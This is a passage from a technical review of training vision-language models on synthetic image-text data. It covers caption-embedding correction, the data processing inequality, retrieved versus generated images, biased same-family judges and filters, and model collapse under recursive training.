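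The later paper's method, ReVision, pre-trains on text embeddings but uses real images for instruction tuning. It shifts and rescales the captions:

t′ = μ_I + s × (t − μ_T), with s = √(V_I / V_T),

where V_I and V_T are the average squared distances of image and text embeddings from their means. It then sets each vector's length to 1. This moves the mean slightly, so ReVision corrects the mean again and restores the length. About 10,000 images and 10,000 unrelated captions are enough to estimate these statistics, though statistics from general images fit medical ones poorly. Because ReVision adjusts only the captions, it can take a single photograph at test time without knowing the mean of a whole set.

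With the same instruction tuning, ReVision averaged 48.1 per cent over 11 benchmarks after pre-training on a million captions, compared with 48.9 for a million real pairs. Two million captions raised it to 49.8. In a separate comparison with more instruction data, the average was 50.2 with the full correction and 47.5 with none. (The paper reports 51.2 for the full correction in its main results, but the individual scores average 50.2.) Real images in the second stage evidently make up for much of the mismatch in the first.

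Other researchers use a small number of real pairs instead. In *MSP*, Moseley, Reza and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear map from text embeddings to image embeddings with 500 pairs and tested it on another 500. *Platonic Reasoning* (2026) replaces CLIP's shared space with a linear map, fitted on a few pairs, between a text encoder and DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. A language model trained only on text then takes the mapped image embeddings as input. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) connects separate encoders with at most 100 pairs to generate images from captions, and finds that additional pairs improve fine details. These methods create a shared space with far fewer pairs than the 400 million used for CLIP.

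### What the caption leaves out

Even a perfect correction can't supply information missing from the caption. "A dog on a beach" doesn't specify where the dog stands, how many umbrellas are behind it or what is written on the lifeguard's hut. A photograph's embedding may contain some of these details, but a VLM trained on the caption's embedding isn't trained to use them. Gu and colleagues note that image embeddings also vary with lighting, background and camera position, which captions rarely describe.

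Unicorn's weakest results fit this account. Yu and colleagues blame its low MME perception and GQA scores partly on trouble with positions and printed text, and partly on missing knowledge of subjects such as landmarks and artworks. The ReVision experiments provide a more detailed comparison, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Unicorn | ReVision, 1M captions | 1M real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPE (relations between objects) | 42.3 | 79.6 | 80.9 |
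| MME | 60.2 | 72.2 | 73.6 |
| MMMU (university-level questions) | 36.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| LogicVista (visual logic) | 29.5 | 21.0 | 23.3 |

Unicorn did far worse on CRPE, which tests relations between objects, but better on the two tests that demand more reasoning. ReVision had also pre-trained on text, yet it nearly matched the model trained on real pairs on CRPE, so instruction tuning on real images seems to teach most of what the captions left out. But the instruction data also differed in content. Unicorn's included more reasoning tasks, which probably explains its lead on the two reasoning tests.

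Training on images instead of text helped least with counting. On VQAv2's number questions, CLOSE scored 43.4 per cent with tuned noise, and the version trained on images scored 44.8. The gap was wider on yes-or-no questions (79.4 against 83.2) and on the remaining questions (51.1 against 54.9). Images probably helped so little with counting because both versions received just one CLIP vector for the whole scene. Details missing from the captions can't explain the whole gap on other questions. On VQA-E, whose questions the captions can answer, CLOSE still trailed the image-trained version by 3.6 points, about the same as its 3.5-point gap on VQAv2.

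ReVision did worse with long captions than with short ones, averaging 48.7 per cent instead of 50.2. The text encoder cuts off captions that exceed its limit, and long captions often include remarks about mood or context that describe nothing visible. Their embeddings also started further from those of the images, with a distance of 0.51 between the means instead of 0.39. The long and short captions came from different collections, so length may not be the only cause.

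## Whether synthetic pairs add anything new

A text-to-image model learns from captioned photographs, so a VLM might do just as well by training on those photographs directly. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) bases this objection to synthetic pairs on a theorem from information theory and then tests it.

### The data processing inequality

Let W be an unknown fact about the world, D the data that trained a generator, and S the data that the generator produces. The mutual information I(W; D) is the average number of bits by which D reduces uncertainty about W. If W affects S only through D, then

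I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D).

This is the data processing inequality. It holds for any way of turning D into S, including random ones.

For example, suppose an aircraft has either two or four engines and both are equally likely, so W is worth 1 bit. Clear photographs settle the question, which makes I(W; D) = 1. If a generator trained on them draws the right number of engines 90 per cent of the time, a single picture provides

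1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits.

More pictures can bring the total closer to 1 bit but never above it. If every photograph hid the engines, I(W; D) would be 0, and no number of generated pictures would help.

The same assumption implies that I(W; S | D) = 0, so a student who already knows everything in D can learn nothing more about W from S. This is the exact form of the circularity objection. It applies only if the student has learned everything in D and D is the only source of S, and in practice often neither is true.

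### What the inequality leaves open

Many student models have never trained on D. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on charts generated with GPT-4 Turbo, LLaVA could learn anything that GPT-4 Turbo had learned and LLaVA had not. The inequality limits the student to what the generator has learned, which still leaves the student a lot to learn when the generator is much stronger.

Many pipelines also have more than one source of information. If a checker trained on other data D′ selects which pictures to keep, the limit rises to I(W; D, D′). In the aircraft example, a checker that has the correct number of engines could discard the wrong 10 per cent of pictures. Each remaining picture would then provide the full 1 bit, and the extra 0.47 bits would come from the checker.

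Running a program on known inputs adds no information in this sense, but it can still produce something worth learning. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the example of AlphaZero, which started from the rules of chess and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. Standard information theory implies that it learned almost nothing, because the rules already determine everything about the game. Finzi and colleagues reply that this assumes a learner with unlimited computing power. Any real learner has limited computing power, so it can learn something new from the result of a long computation.

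Decryption is a simpler case. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) explains that an encrypted message can have high mutual information with an opponent's plans and still be useless until someone decrypts it. It describes decryption as creating usable information, which violates the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that processing only makes existing information more usable, which does not violate the inequality. The two papers disagree about definitions, but both accept that processing can help a limited learner.

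However, not every computation helps. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a simple rule. Under one rule, the models learned the pattern quickly and had little left to learn. Under another, the outcome looked random and the models made no progress. A third rule produced a mixture of randomness and structure, and the models kept improving with more training. Finzi and colleagues advise using computations that are hard to reverse. Drawing a chart is a good candidate, because a plotting library easily turns values into pixels, but a VLM has trouble recovering the values.

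The objection is even weaker for a clock face, because the label describes only the time shown, which the positions of the hands fix by convention. A program can draw all 720 hour-and-minute settings equally often and label each one correctly, even if most clocks in web photographs show 10:10. A program can vary and label a graph's values in the same way, as long as the question is only about the graph.

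Finally, generated data can present familiar information in better proportions. Even if only one web photograph in a million shows an aardvark, a generator can draw enough aardvarks to fill a tenth of the training set. But a developer with access to the photographs could also search them for aardvarks, and Geng and colleagues tested this alternative.

### Searching the generator's own training data

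SynCLR, the image encoder that Tian and colleagues trained on generated pictures, did as well as encoders trained on photographs. Geng and colleagues considered such comparisons incomplete. SynCLR's captions covered the categories in its tests, while the photographs came from general web collections. Its performance could therefore have come from choosing relevant subjects rather than from generating images.

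To separate these explanations, they used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and LAION-2B, the web collection of 2 billion pairs on which it had trained. For each of five image-recognition tests, they built two training sets:

- **Generated images.** An LLM wrote captions containing the test's category names, and Stable Diffusion illustrated them.
- **Retrieved images.** A search of LAION-2B found photographs whose captions contained a category name, or whose CLIP embeddings were close to it.

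They kept the 30 per cent of images in each category with the highest CLIP similarity to the category name, and removed retrieved images that duplicated test images. Then they fine-tuned a CLIP image encoder on each set.

The tests covered general objects (ImageNet), textures, aircraft, cars and flowers. Retrieved images matched or beat an equal number of generated ones on every test. The gap was particularly large on aircraft, where the task is to name the aeroplane's model. The table shows accuracy after the researchers froze the encoder and trained one extra layer on each test's training photographs.

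| Images used for fine-tuning | Number | Accuracy on aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.9% |
| Generated | 139,000 | 68.7% |
| Generated | 250,000 | 70.7% |
| Generated | 500,000 | about 72% |
| Retrieved | 15,000 | about 72% |
| Retrieved | 139,000 | 82.7% |

Matching 15,000 retrieved images took about 33 times as many generated ones. Even then, the model trained on generated images learned less about the names of aircraft. Without the extra layer, it scored 28.9 per cent, compared with 39.5 per cent for the model trained on retrieved images.

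Generated images did worse still on ImageNet, cars and flowers, where they lowered the accuracy measured without the extra layer. Retrieved images never lowered it. On textures, 110,000 generated images raised accuracy from 56.3 to 59.6 per cent, but adding more lowered it again. Adding generated aircraft images to the full set of retrieved ones also gave a worse result than using the retrieved ones alone.

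Geng and colleagues blame small artefacts in the generated pictures, such as blurred edges, and errors in important details. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but the generated pictures of it often showed the wrong engines or wheels.

To tell these flaws apart, the researchers added noise to the retrieved photographs and used Stable Diffusion to remove it. With moderate noise, this left the engines in place but introduced the generator's artefacts. Any amount of this treatment lowered accuracy on aircraft, so the artefacts do some of the harm. The wrong details also contribute, because the treated photographs were still better training data than fully generated pictures. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed until the noise was fairly strong, probably because a cat is still recognisable with a few artefacts.

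The CLIP encoder in these experiments had trained on LAION-2B, so it had probably already seen most of the retrieved photographs. Training on them still raised its aircraft score by 17.8 points. Data that a model has already seen can therefore be very useful, because it concentrates training on the task.

In Synth², by contrast, adding a million generated pairs helped more than adding a million real ones, even though the generator had trained on the same photographs as the VLM. Both results can hold because Synth² sampled its extra real pairs from general web collections, while Geng and colleagues searched for photographs that suited each test. Balanced generated data can help more than a random sample of the web but less than well-chosen photographs. Synth²'s captions also brought in knowledge from Gemini Pro, and its task of describing everyday scenes depends less on fine details than telling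 aircraft apart does.

The retrieval experiment tested only image classification, and it used only Stable Diffusion 1.x models because no other modern generator had public training data at the time. Geng and colleagues point out that retrieval is impossible when a generator's training data is private. They also suggest generating combinations that are rare or missing in the training data, since no search can find those.

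### More images from the same generator

A developer can always generate more images, so their disadvantage might disappear with scale. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, tested this with Stable Diffusion and two Google generators, Imagen and Muse. Over a wide range, the error measure (the loss) L fell with the number of training images N according to a power law,

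L ∝ N⁻ᵏ.

The larger k is, the more extra images reduce the loss. With k = 0.1, ten times as many images would reduce it by about 21 per cent, and with k = 0.3 they would halve it.

For classifiers trained on ImageNet categories and tested on real photographs, k was smaller for generated images than for real ones, so the gap widened with more data. Better prompts and settings that produced more varied pictures helped but did not close the gap. Past about 4 million images, the gains slowed further, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the size of the classifier.

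The main cause was that the generators couldn't draw some categories correctly. Across the 1,000 categories, k was higher where an existing classifier could recognise the generated pictures, but it had almost no relation to how varied the pictures were. The prompts in this analysis included captions of real ImageNet photographs, which supplied much of the variety, so this result need not conflict with Adamkiewicz and colleagues' finding that newer generators produce too little variety.

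Generated images did better when the test images looked different from the training photographs. Large sets of images generated by Muse beat the real ImageNet training set on sketches and on a collection of art and other renditions.

Fan and colleagues also trained CLIP models on up to 371 million captions from LAION. They paired the captions with the original images, with images from Stable Diffusion, or with both. When they used both, they picked one of the two images at random each time a caption came up. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on 15 image-recognition tests.

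| Captions | Generated images | Real images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.9 | 9.9 | 16.5 |
| 4 million | 21.0 | 31.4 | 36.9 |
| 16 million | 33.9 | 49.8 | 51.9 |
| 128 million | 42.9 | 62.3 | 63.4 |
| 371 million | 48.8 | 65.7 | 66.1 |

The model trained on 371 million generated images did slightly worse than the one trained on 16 million real images. Adding generated images to real ones helped a lot with 1 million captions and hardly at all with 371 million. This is what the inequality would suggest. Stable Diffusion had learned from about 2 billion pairs, so a model with only 1 million real pairs could learn a lot from the images it generated, while a model with 371 million had less to gain. Having two different images for each caption probably also helped, and would matter more in a small dataset.

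Some individual results differ from the averages. With all 371 million captions, adding generated images raised accuracy on textures from 50.1 to 56.8 per cent and on aircraft from 14.2 to 17.2, but lowered it on flowers from 67.0 to 61.6. The gain on aircraft doesn't contradict the findings of Geng and colleagues, who added generated aircraft to a set that already contained 139,000 relevant photographs.

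### Replacing photographs and adding to them

*Diffusion Noise Optimization for Synthetic VLM Training* (2026) starts from the observation that models get worse as the share of generated images in their training data grows. It trains CLIP models on CC3M, a web collection of about 3 million pairs, and either replaces some of the real images with generated ones or adds generated images to the full set.

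The paper also proposes a remedy. The image generators it uses turn random noise into a picture step by step, so different starting noise gives a different picture for the same caption. The method adjusts the starting noise, without changing the generator, until the picture matches the caption well according to several embedding models.

The table shows how often the trained model ranked the right match first when searching for images by caption or captions by image. Each figure is a percentage, averaged over six scores from three photo collections. The generator is a small version of Stable Diffusion. Percentages in the left column are relative to the size of the full real set.

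| Generated images | Replacing real images | Replacing, noise adjusted | Added to all real images | Added, noise adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.6 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| 20% | 22.4 | 23.7 | 24.2 | 21.6 |
| 40% | 21.9 | 22.8 | 26.0 | 26.9 |
| 60% | 20.2 | 21.3 | 26.6 | 27.7 |
| 80% | 16.4 | 19.7 | 27.5 | 28.6 |
| 100% | 12.9 | 14.5 | 27.6 | 28.6 |

Replacing up to 40 per cent of the photographs with generated images did no harm, but replacing all of them cut the score by 40 per cent. Adding generated images while keeping all the photographs improved the model, even when generated images made up half the training set. The damage therefore comes mostly from losing photographs rather than from adding generated images. Some of the benefit of adding images may come from longer training, because the models go through their data 40 times and a larger set means more steps.

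Adjusting the noise usually raised the score by 1 to 3 points. The exception is the score of 21.6 for adding 20 per cent generated data, which suggests that single runs can vary by a few points. The adjustment helped more with SD-Turbo, a faster generator, raising the score for all-generated data from 9.9 to 15.0. Running the small generator for more steps per picture, without adjusting the noise, did slightly better than the adjustment on classification but worse on retrieval.

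The remedy is still subject to the data processing inequality, because the knowledge it adds comes from the embedding models, which learned from their own data how well pictures match captions. It also rewards matching rather than variety. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington et al., 2025) also adjusts the noise, but to get more varied pictures from generators that otherwise produce nearly the same one each time.

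### Detail lost in newer generators

Newer generators have not closed the gap with photographs. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that object detectors, like classifiers, did worse when trained on images from newer generators. A detector trained on real ImageNet photographs scored 20.2 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 11.9 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), 11.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 (early 2024) and 6.5 for Flux-dev (later in 2024). The same model drew the boxes around objects in every training set, so better human labels don't explain the difference. However, the prompts were bare category names, which suit newer generators least.

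Many generators work on a compressed version of an image and expand it into pixels at the end. To test how much information this loses, Adamkiewicz and colleagues compressed and expanded real photographs, without generating anything, and trained classifiers on the results. Accuracy fell only from 73.0 to about 70 per cent. But when they filtered the images so that only fine detail remained, it fell from 51.6 to about 37 per cent. Flux's compression did no better on this second test than Stable Diffusion 1.5's, so some fine detail is lost however good the rest of the generator is.

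### Filters that share the student's blind spots

Developers often use CLIP to filter images and then train a CLIP-based model on what remains. SynthVLM does this with a VLM that has a CLIP encoder. In *Is Synthetic Data from Generative Models Ready for Image Recognition?* (2022), He, Sun and colleagues generated images of each category, discarded those that CLIP couldn't classify confidently, and used the rest to tune a classifier on top of CLIP itself. In the best version, they also used CLIP's scores as the training targets.

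The method still raised average accuracy over 17 tests from 55.1 to 59.5 per cent for one CLIP model and from 65.4 to 68.3 per cent for a stronger one. The generator provided information that CLIP lacked, and the filter removed some bad pictures. On a test of small photographs of common objects, filtering raised accuracy from 77.2 to 80.0 per cent.

The filter's weakness is that it also removes correct pictures. Suppose 80 of 100 generated pictures are correct, and CLIP accepts 60 of the correct ones and 5 of the wrong ones. Filtering raises the share of correct pictures from 80 to 92 per cent, but it discards the 20 correct pictures that CLIP failed to recognise, the ones that could have corrected its mistakes.

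Using several models as filters reduces the influence of any one model's bias, but it can discard almost all the pictures. If three models each accept 30 per cent independently, fewer than 3 per cent pass all three. *Diffusion Noise Optimization for Synthetic VLM Training* gives this as a reason to adjust the noise before drawing the picture instead of filtering afterwards. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence if they learned from the same web pages.

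### Judges from the same family

The same problem arises when one family of models writes the data, checks it and scores the results. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that several VLMs gave unusually high scores to their own captions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a perfect score to one of its captions that most other judges rated below their average. Models also tended to favour captions from related models. Among VLMs built on Qwen, nine of the 12 pairings of a judge with another Qwen-based model showed a positive bias. The problem varies by model, and GPT-4o had relatively little bias towards itself.

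A model trained on synthetic data can inherit this advantage. *Preference Leakage* (2025) trained language models on data generated by other models and used a model to judge the results. Its measure of favouritism was 23.6 per cent when the same model generated the data and judged the results, 8.9 per cent when the two were different models from the same series, and 2.8 per cent when they came from different series within a family. The experiments used text, but a VLM that has picked up the style of the model that generated its data would probably get the same benefit.

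A related judge may score answers highly because they are better, so a high score doesn't prove bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores for its own answers with reference judgements of their quality. For example, if a judge gives its own answers 8 out of 10 and the reference judgements give them 7.5, the bias is half a point, even if the judge gives other models' answers only 6.

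People can also check a pipeline's output. In VisionFoundry, one Gemini model checks pictures made by another, so mistakes that both models make could get through. Zhou and colleagues audited the results by hand and found hardly any. For simple visible facts, using two models from the same family apparently did little harm.

### Tests made by the training pipeline

A test from the same pipeline as the training data can exaggerate progress, as when LLaVA gained far more on Zhang and colleagues' own charts than on ChartQA. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, examine how much such a test can guarantee. Suppose the labels follow the same rule in real and synthetic images, and no kind of image is more than C times as common in reality as in the synthetic data. Then

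error on real images ≤ C × error on synthetic images.

If the generator never produces some kinds of real images, no finite C exists and the guarantee fails. A model could be perfect on the synthetic test and wrong on every real image the generator misses. A guarantee is still possible if neither the model's output nor the correct label can change abruptly between similar images, and if most real images are close enough to synthetic ones.

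To find out which case applies in practice, Odunlami and colleagues had a VLM describe 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears. FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated images from all the descriptions, and HunyuanImage 3.0 did so from 1,000 of them. A neural network then learned to tell the photographs from the generated images almost perfectly, even though many of the generated images looked realistic. This suggests that the generators cover little of the range of real images.

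The researchers then trained a classifier on correctly labelled synthetic images and deliberately mislabelled real ones. Its error was at most 0.5 per cent on synthetic images but reached 99.25 per cent on real ones, so testing only on synthetic images would not have revealed the problem.

Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a model. When Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 different networks on synthetic images alone, those with lower error on synthetic images tended to have lower error on real ones. For Qwen-Image, differences in synthetic error accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in real error. A synthetic test can therefore help a developer choose between similar models, but it doesn't show how well the chosen model will work on photographs.

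An independent test needs images that the pipeline didn't make and answers that come from people or measurements. Yang and colleagues' small NutritionQA test, for example, uses photographs that CoSyn didn't make. Marking answers by exact match is safest, and if a model judges them instead, it should come from a different family than the models that wrote the data. Developers should also use real images to choose training settings and decide when to stop training. Otherwise, the synthetic data influences which model reaches the final test.

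The test images should also be absent from the generator's training data, because a generator that has memorised them can reproduce them in the student's training data. Geng and colleagues could remove duplicates of test images from the photographs they retrieved from LAION-2B because that dataset is public. If a generator's training data is secret, outsiders can neither rule out such leaks nor check whether real images from that data would have worked better.

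## Model collapse when image and text models train on generated data

In most of the experiments so far, the generator stayed the same while a student model learned from its output. Model collapse can happen when each student becomes the generator for the next. Errors too small to matter in one round can then accumulate. Two short calculations show that this happens even when every model fits its training data as well as possible.

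### How repeated sampling loses variety

Suppose the brightness of the sky in a set of photographs follows a normal distribution, and a simple generator draws n values from it. The next model fits a new normal distribution to those values by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the values most probable. It then draws n values from the fitted distribution to train the model after it.

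The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. That mean sits in the middle of whichever values happened to come up, so the distances are slightly too small. If σ₀² is the original variance, the expected variance after k rounds is

E[σₖ²] = (1 − 1/n)ᵏ × σ₀².

With n = 100, each round removes on average 1 per cent of the remaining variance, so about 37 per cent is left after 100 rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Very dark and very bright skies disappear first.

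Statisticians usually correct this bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. This keeps the expected variance constant, but *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. The average stays constant only because a few runs end with a very large variance. With n = 100, the median run keeps about 36 per cent of its variance after 100 rounds with the correction, and about 13 per cent without it.

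The second calculation concerns rare concepts. Suppose one caption in 1,000 mentions an accordion, and a model with exactly the right frequencies writes 1,000 captions. The chance that none of them mentions an accordion is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37 per cent. A model that learns its frequencies only from those captions will never mention one, so accordions can't return. If they survive the first round, they face the same kind of risk in the next:

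| Rounds of 1,000 captions | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that accordions have disappeared | 37% | 53% | 73% | 84% |

Any single run will probably lose accordions, but their average frequency across many runs stays at 1 in 1,000 because they become more common in the runs where they survive. Writing 10,000 captions per round cuts the risk of losing accordions in the first round to about 0.005 per cent. But a concept that appears on average once in a million captions still has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a set of a million.

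Besides sampling error, Shumailov and colleagues list two other sources of error in real models. A model may be unable to represent the true distribution, as when a single normal curve has to fit data with two peaks, or the training procedure may fail to find the best fit. These errors can remove rare cases and can also add things that never existed.

### Language models trained on their own text

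Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages of collapse. In early collapse, a model loses rare cases. In late collapse, its output hardly resembles the original data and often varies far less.

They tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Training on the real articles cut perplexity from 115 to 34. The model then wrote a 64-token continuation for every passage in the collection, and they trained the next model on these continuations. Later models predicted real articles less well than the first one, but they still learned part of the task. When a random tenth of the original data stayed in each round's training set, performance fell only slightly.

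The later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, which fits the calculations above. They also produced passages that the first model would never have generated, which Shumailov and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors. The experiment doesn't show how fast a fully closed loop would collapse. Real passages prompted every continuation, which probably slowed the decline, but beam search may have sped it up, because it looks for the most likely continuation and so leaves out unusual text.

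Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, worked out exact rates for a simpler case, where a model learns only how often each word follows a given phrase. They measured variety as, in effect, the chance that two randomly drawn words differ. If each model trains on n words from the previous one, expected variety falls by a factor of 1 − 1/n per round, just as the variance did. Eventually only one word is left, and each word's chance of being that word equals its original frequency. In their simulations, the number of rounds this takes is roughly proportional to n.

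### Replacing old data or keeping it

All these calculations assume that each generation's data replaces the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with accumulation, in which each model trains on the original data plus everything that earlier models generated. In linear regression, the expected error follows simple formulas. If the first model, which trains on real data, has an error of E₁, the n-th model has

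Eₙ = n × E₁ with replacement,
Eₙ = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E₁ with accumulation.

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Its terms are squared because the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its random errors move the model 1/i as far and add 1/i² as much squared error. By the tenth model, the error has grown by a factor of 10 under replacement and 1.55 under accumulation.

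Replacing all the real data with generated data doubles the student's error in a single step. This matches an older statistical result, cited in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), that an estimate from synthetic data has twice the variance of an estimate from the real data used to generate that synthetic data.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Error rose when generated stories replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers tested all-synthetic sets enlarged to the same size. The models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so this test can't show whether accumulation preserves the variety of human writing.

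Accumulation worked less well for pictures. The researchers trained variational autoencoders, a simple kind of image generator, on photographs of celebrities. When generated images replaced the earlier data, the generators ended up drawing essentially one face. When generated images were added to the earlier data, the error still grew, though much more slowly. The faces still differed in major features such as gender, but glasses and other accessories seemed to disappear. A model can therefore have an acceptable average error and still lose rare details.

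### How much real data is enough

Seddik and colleagues considered a series of models, each trained on N real examples and n synthetic ones from the previous model. They derived a limit on n that guarantees that later models stay close to the first. The limit grows only with the logarithm of N, so ten times as much real data allows just a few more synthetic examples.

Seddik and colleagues conclude that synthetic data should be much scarcer than real data. But this limit is a sufficient condition for avoiding collapse, so exceeding it doesn't imply collapse. Under their formula, variety barely falls even when synthetic examples far outnumber real ones, provided that N is large. In their simulations, though, the word frequencies drifted further from the first model's as n grew.

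Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a bleaker conclusion. They studied regression on a mixture in which the synthetic labels follow a slightly different rule from the real ones. As the dataset grows with a fixed synthetic share p, the extra error approaches

p² × (the mismatch between the two rules).

More data of the same kind can't reduce the error below this floor, and the researchers call that collapse even when p is 1 per cent. But the floor can be very low. Suppose the mismatch and the variance of the label noise both equal 1. With 1 per cent synthetic data, the floor is 0.0001, which starts to matter only at around 10,000 training examples per parameter. With 50 per cent, the floor is 0.25 and matters at a few examples per parameter. The theory also predicts that collapse is generally worse in larger models when the mismatch is large, although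 this can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, proved that for normal distributions, any fixed share of new real data is enough for the model to converge to the true distribution. Each round adds a batch of real and generated samples to the accumulated data, and the model trains on all the samples alike. Dohmatob and colleagues' floor doesn't appear here because the generated samples improve as the model does, whereas the mismatch in Dohmatob and colleagues' setup stays the same.

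Convergence can be very slow, though. If less than half of each batch is generated, doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the squared error of the estimated mean. If 90 per cent is generated, the number of rounds must increase about 32-fold to halve that error. A long-run guarantee is therefore of limited use to a developer who plans five or ten rounds.

The guarantees also depend on the kind of model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases where those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily quickly.

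### What researchers mean by collapse

Part of this disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three concern error on real data, which may rise slightly, catastrophically or without limit. Four concern the output, which may lose variety, lose rare cases, blend categories together or include invented ones. The last is that extra data helps less than it should.

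Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same result because they define collapse differently. In one experiment on generated faces, a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because quality had dropped. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising. Dohmatob and colleagues would count a permanent error of 0.0001 as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues would not count a permanent increase of 64 per cent.

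Shumailov and colleagues proved that the fitted normal distribution moves infinitely far from the original on average. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this comes from random drift in the mean, which is a separate effect from the shrinking variance. With 100 samples per round, the mean typically moves by about one original standard deviation in 100 rounds.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions assume that developers delete all earlier data, which doesn't happen on the web. In a simple model with a fixed list of possible outcomes, the number of generations before only one outcome remains is proportional to the size of the dataset, so with as much text as the web contains, collapse would take trillions of generations. They expect models to lose rare data, but they can't predict how much or how soon. Schaeffer also co-wrote the paper on accumulation, so this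 isn't a neutral review, but the vanishing glasses support the warning about rare data.

### An image generator and a captioner in a loop

Most of this research uses one model and one kind of data. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, tested the two kinds of model that make image–text pairs. The image generator was Stable Diffusion (version 1.5 according to the paper's text, 1.4 according to its tables). The captioner was BLIP-2, a VLM. The researchers started with 1,000 captioned photographs from COCO and ran three kinds of loop for ten generations:

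- **One model alone.** Stable Diffusion illustrated the 1,000 captions, trained on its own pictures paired with the original captions, and repeated the process. Separately, BLIP-2 captioned the 1,000 photographs and trained on its own captions.
- **With a frozen relabeller.** One model trained while the other stayed fixed and replaced the other half of each pair. For example, a fixed BLIP-2 wrote new captions for Stable Diffusion's latest pictures.
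- **Both models training.** Each model trained on the generated pairs before helping to make the next ones.

To judge the pictures, Hu and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance (FID). An image-recognition network turns each picture into a vector, and FID compares the vectors of real and generated pictures. If μ_r and μ_g are the two means and Σ_r and Σ_g the covariance matrices, which describe how the numbers in the vectors vary together,

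FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID is zero if the two sets have the same means and covariances. For captions, the researchers used BLEU-4, which measures how many runs of one to four words a caption shares with captions that people wrote. It goes from 0 to 1, and captioners tuned on COCO usually score around 0.4.

The table shows the scores after ten generations. The first row is a comparison without recursion, in which the models kept training on the original model's output.

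| Training | FID (lower is better) | BLEU-4 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation output only | 242.1 | 0.039 |
| One model alone | 253.2 | 0.017 |
| With a frozen relabeller | 223.1 | 0.032 |
| Both models training | 312.5 | 0.009 |

Stable Diffusion's pictures became less varied, as measured by the spread of their CLIP embeddings. Background objects and fine details disappeared, and colours became more saturated. CLIPScore rose at the same time because the pictures contained fewer details that the captions didn't mention. A developer who monitored only how well the pictures matched their captions would have thought the data was improving.

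The pictures also showed more women over time. Hu and colleagues asked for 100 pictures of people in each of ten occupations, without specifying gender. By the tenth generation, the share of women had generally risen, even in occupations where the original model already drew mostly women. When the researchers reduced the colour saturation after each generation, the gender balance in most occupations moved back towards the original, so the error in colour had apparently affected what the pictures showed.

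BLIP-2's captions changed in the opposite direction. By the tenth generation, they used about 200 more distinct tokens than the captions of a model trained on real captions, and their embeddings were more spread out, but their grammar had broken down. CLIPScore, which measures how well a caption matches its image, rose until the third generation. CIDEr, which gives more weight to distinctive words, rose until the fifth. A few generations of training on generated captions can therefore improve a captioner's choice of words before further generations damage its grammar.

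Hu and colleagues suggest that the captions became more varied because the photographs were varied. The photographs in this loop were real and never changed, so only the captions could deteriorate. The extra vocabulary may be partly accumulated error, like the improbable passages that Shumailov and colleagues found, so greater variety doesn't necessarily mean better data.

Recursion added only 11 points to the pictures' FID, which was already 242.1 after training on first-generation output alone. Overfitting is one likely reason the FID was so high without recursion. Each generation had 2,000 training steps with eight pictures per step, which is 16 passes through the same 1,000 pairs, or 160 passes over ten generations. Recursion damaged the captions more, cutting BLEU-4 by more than half.

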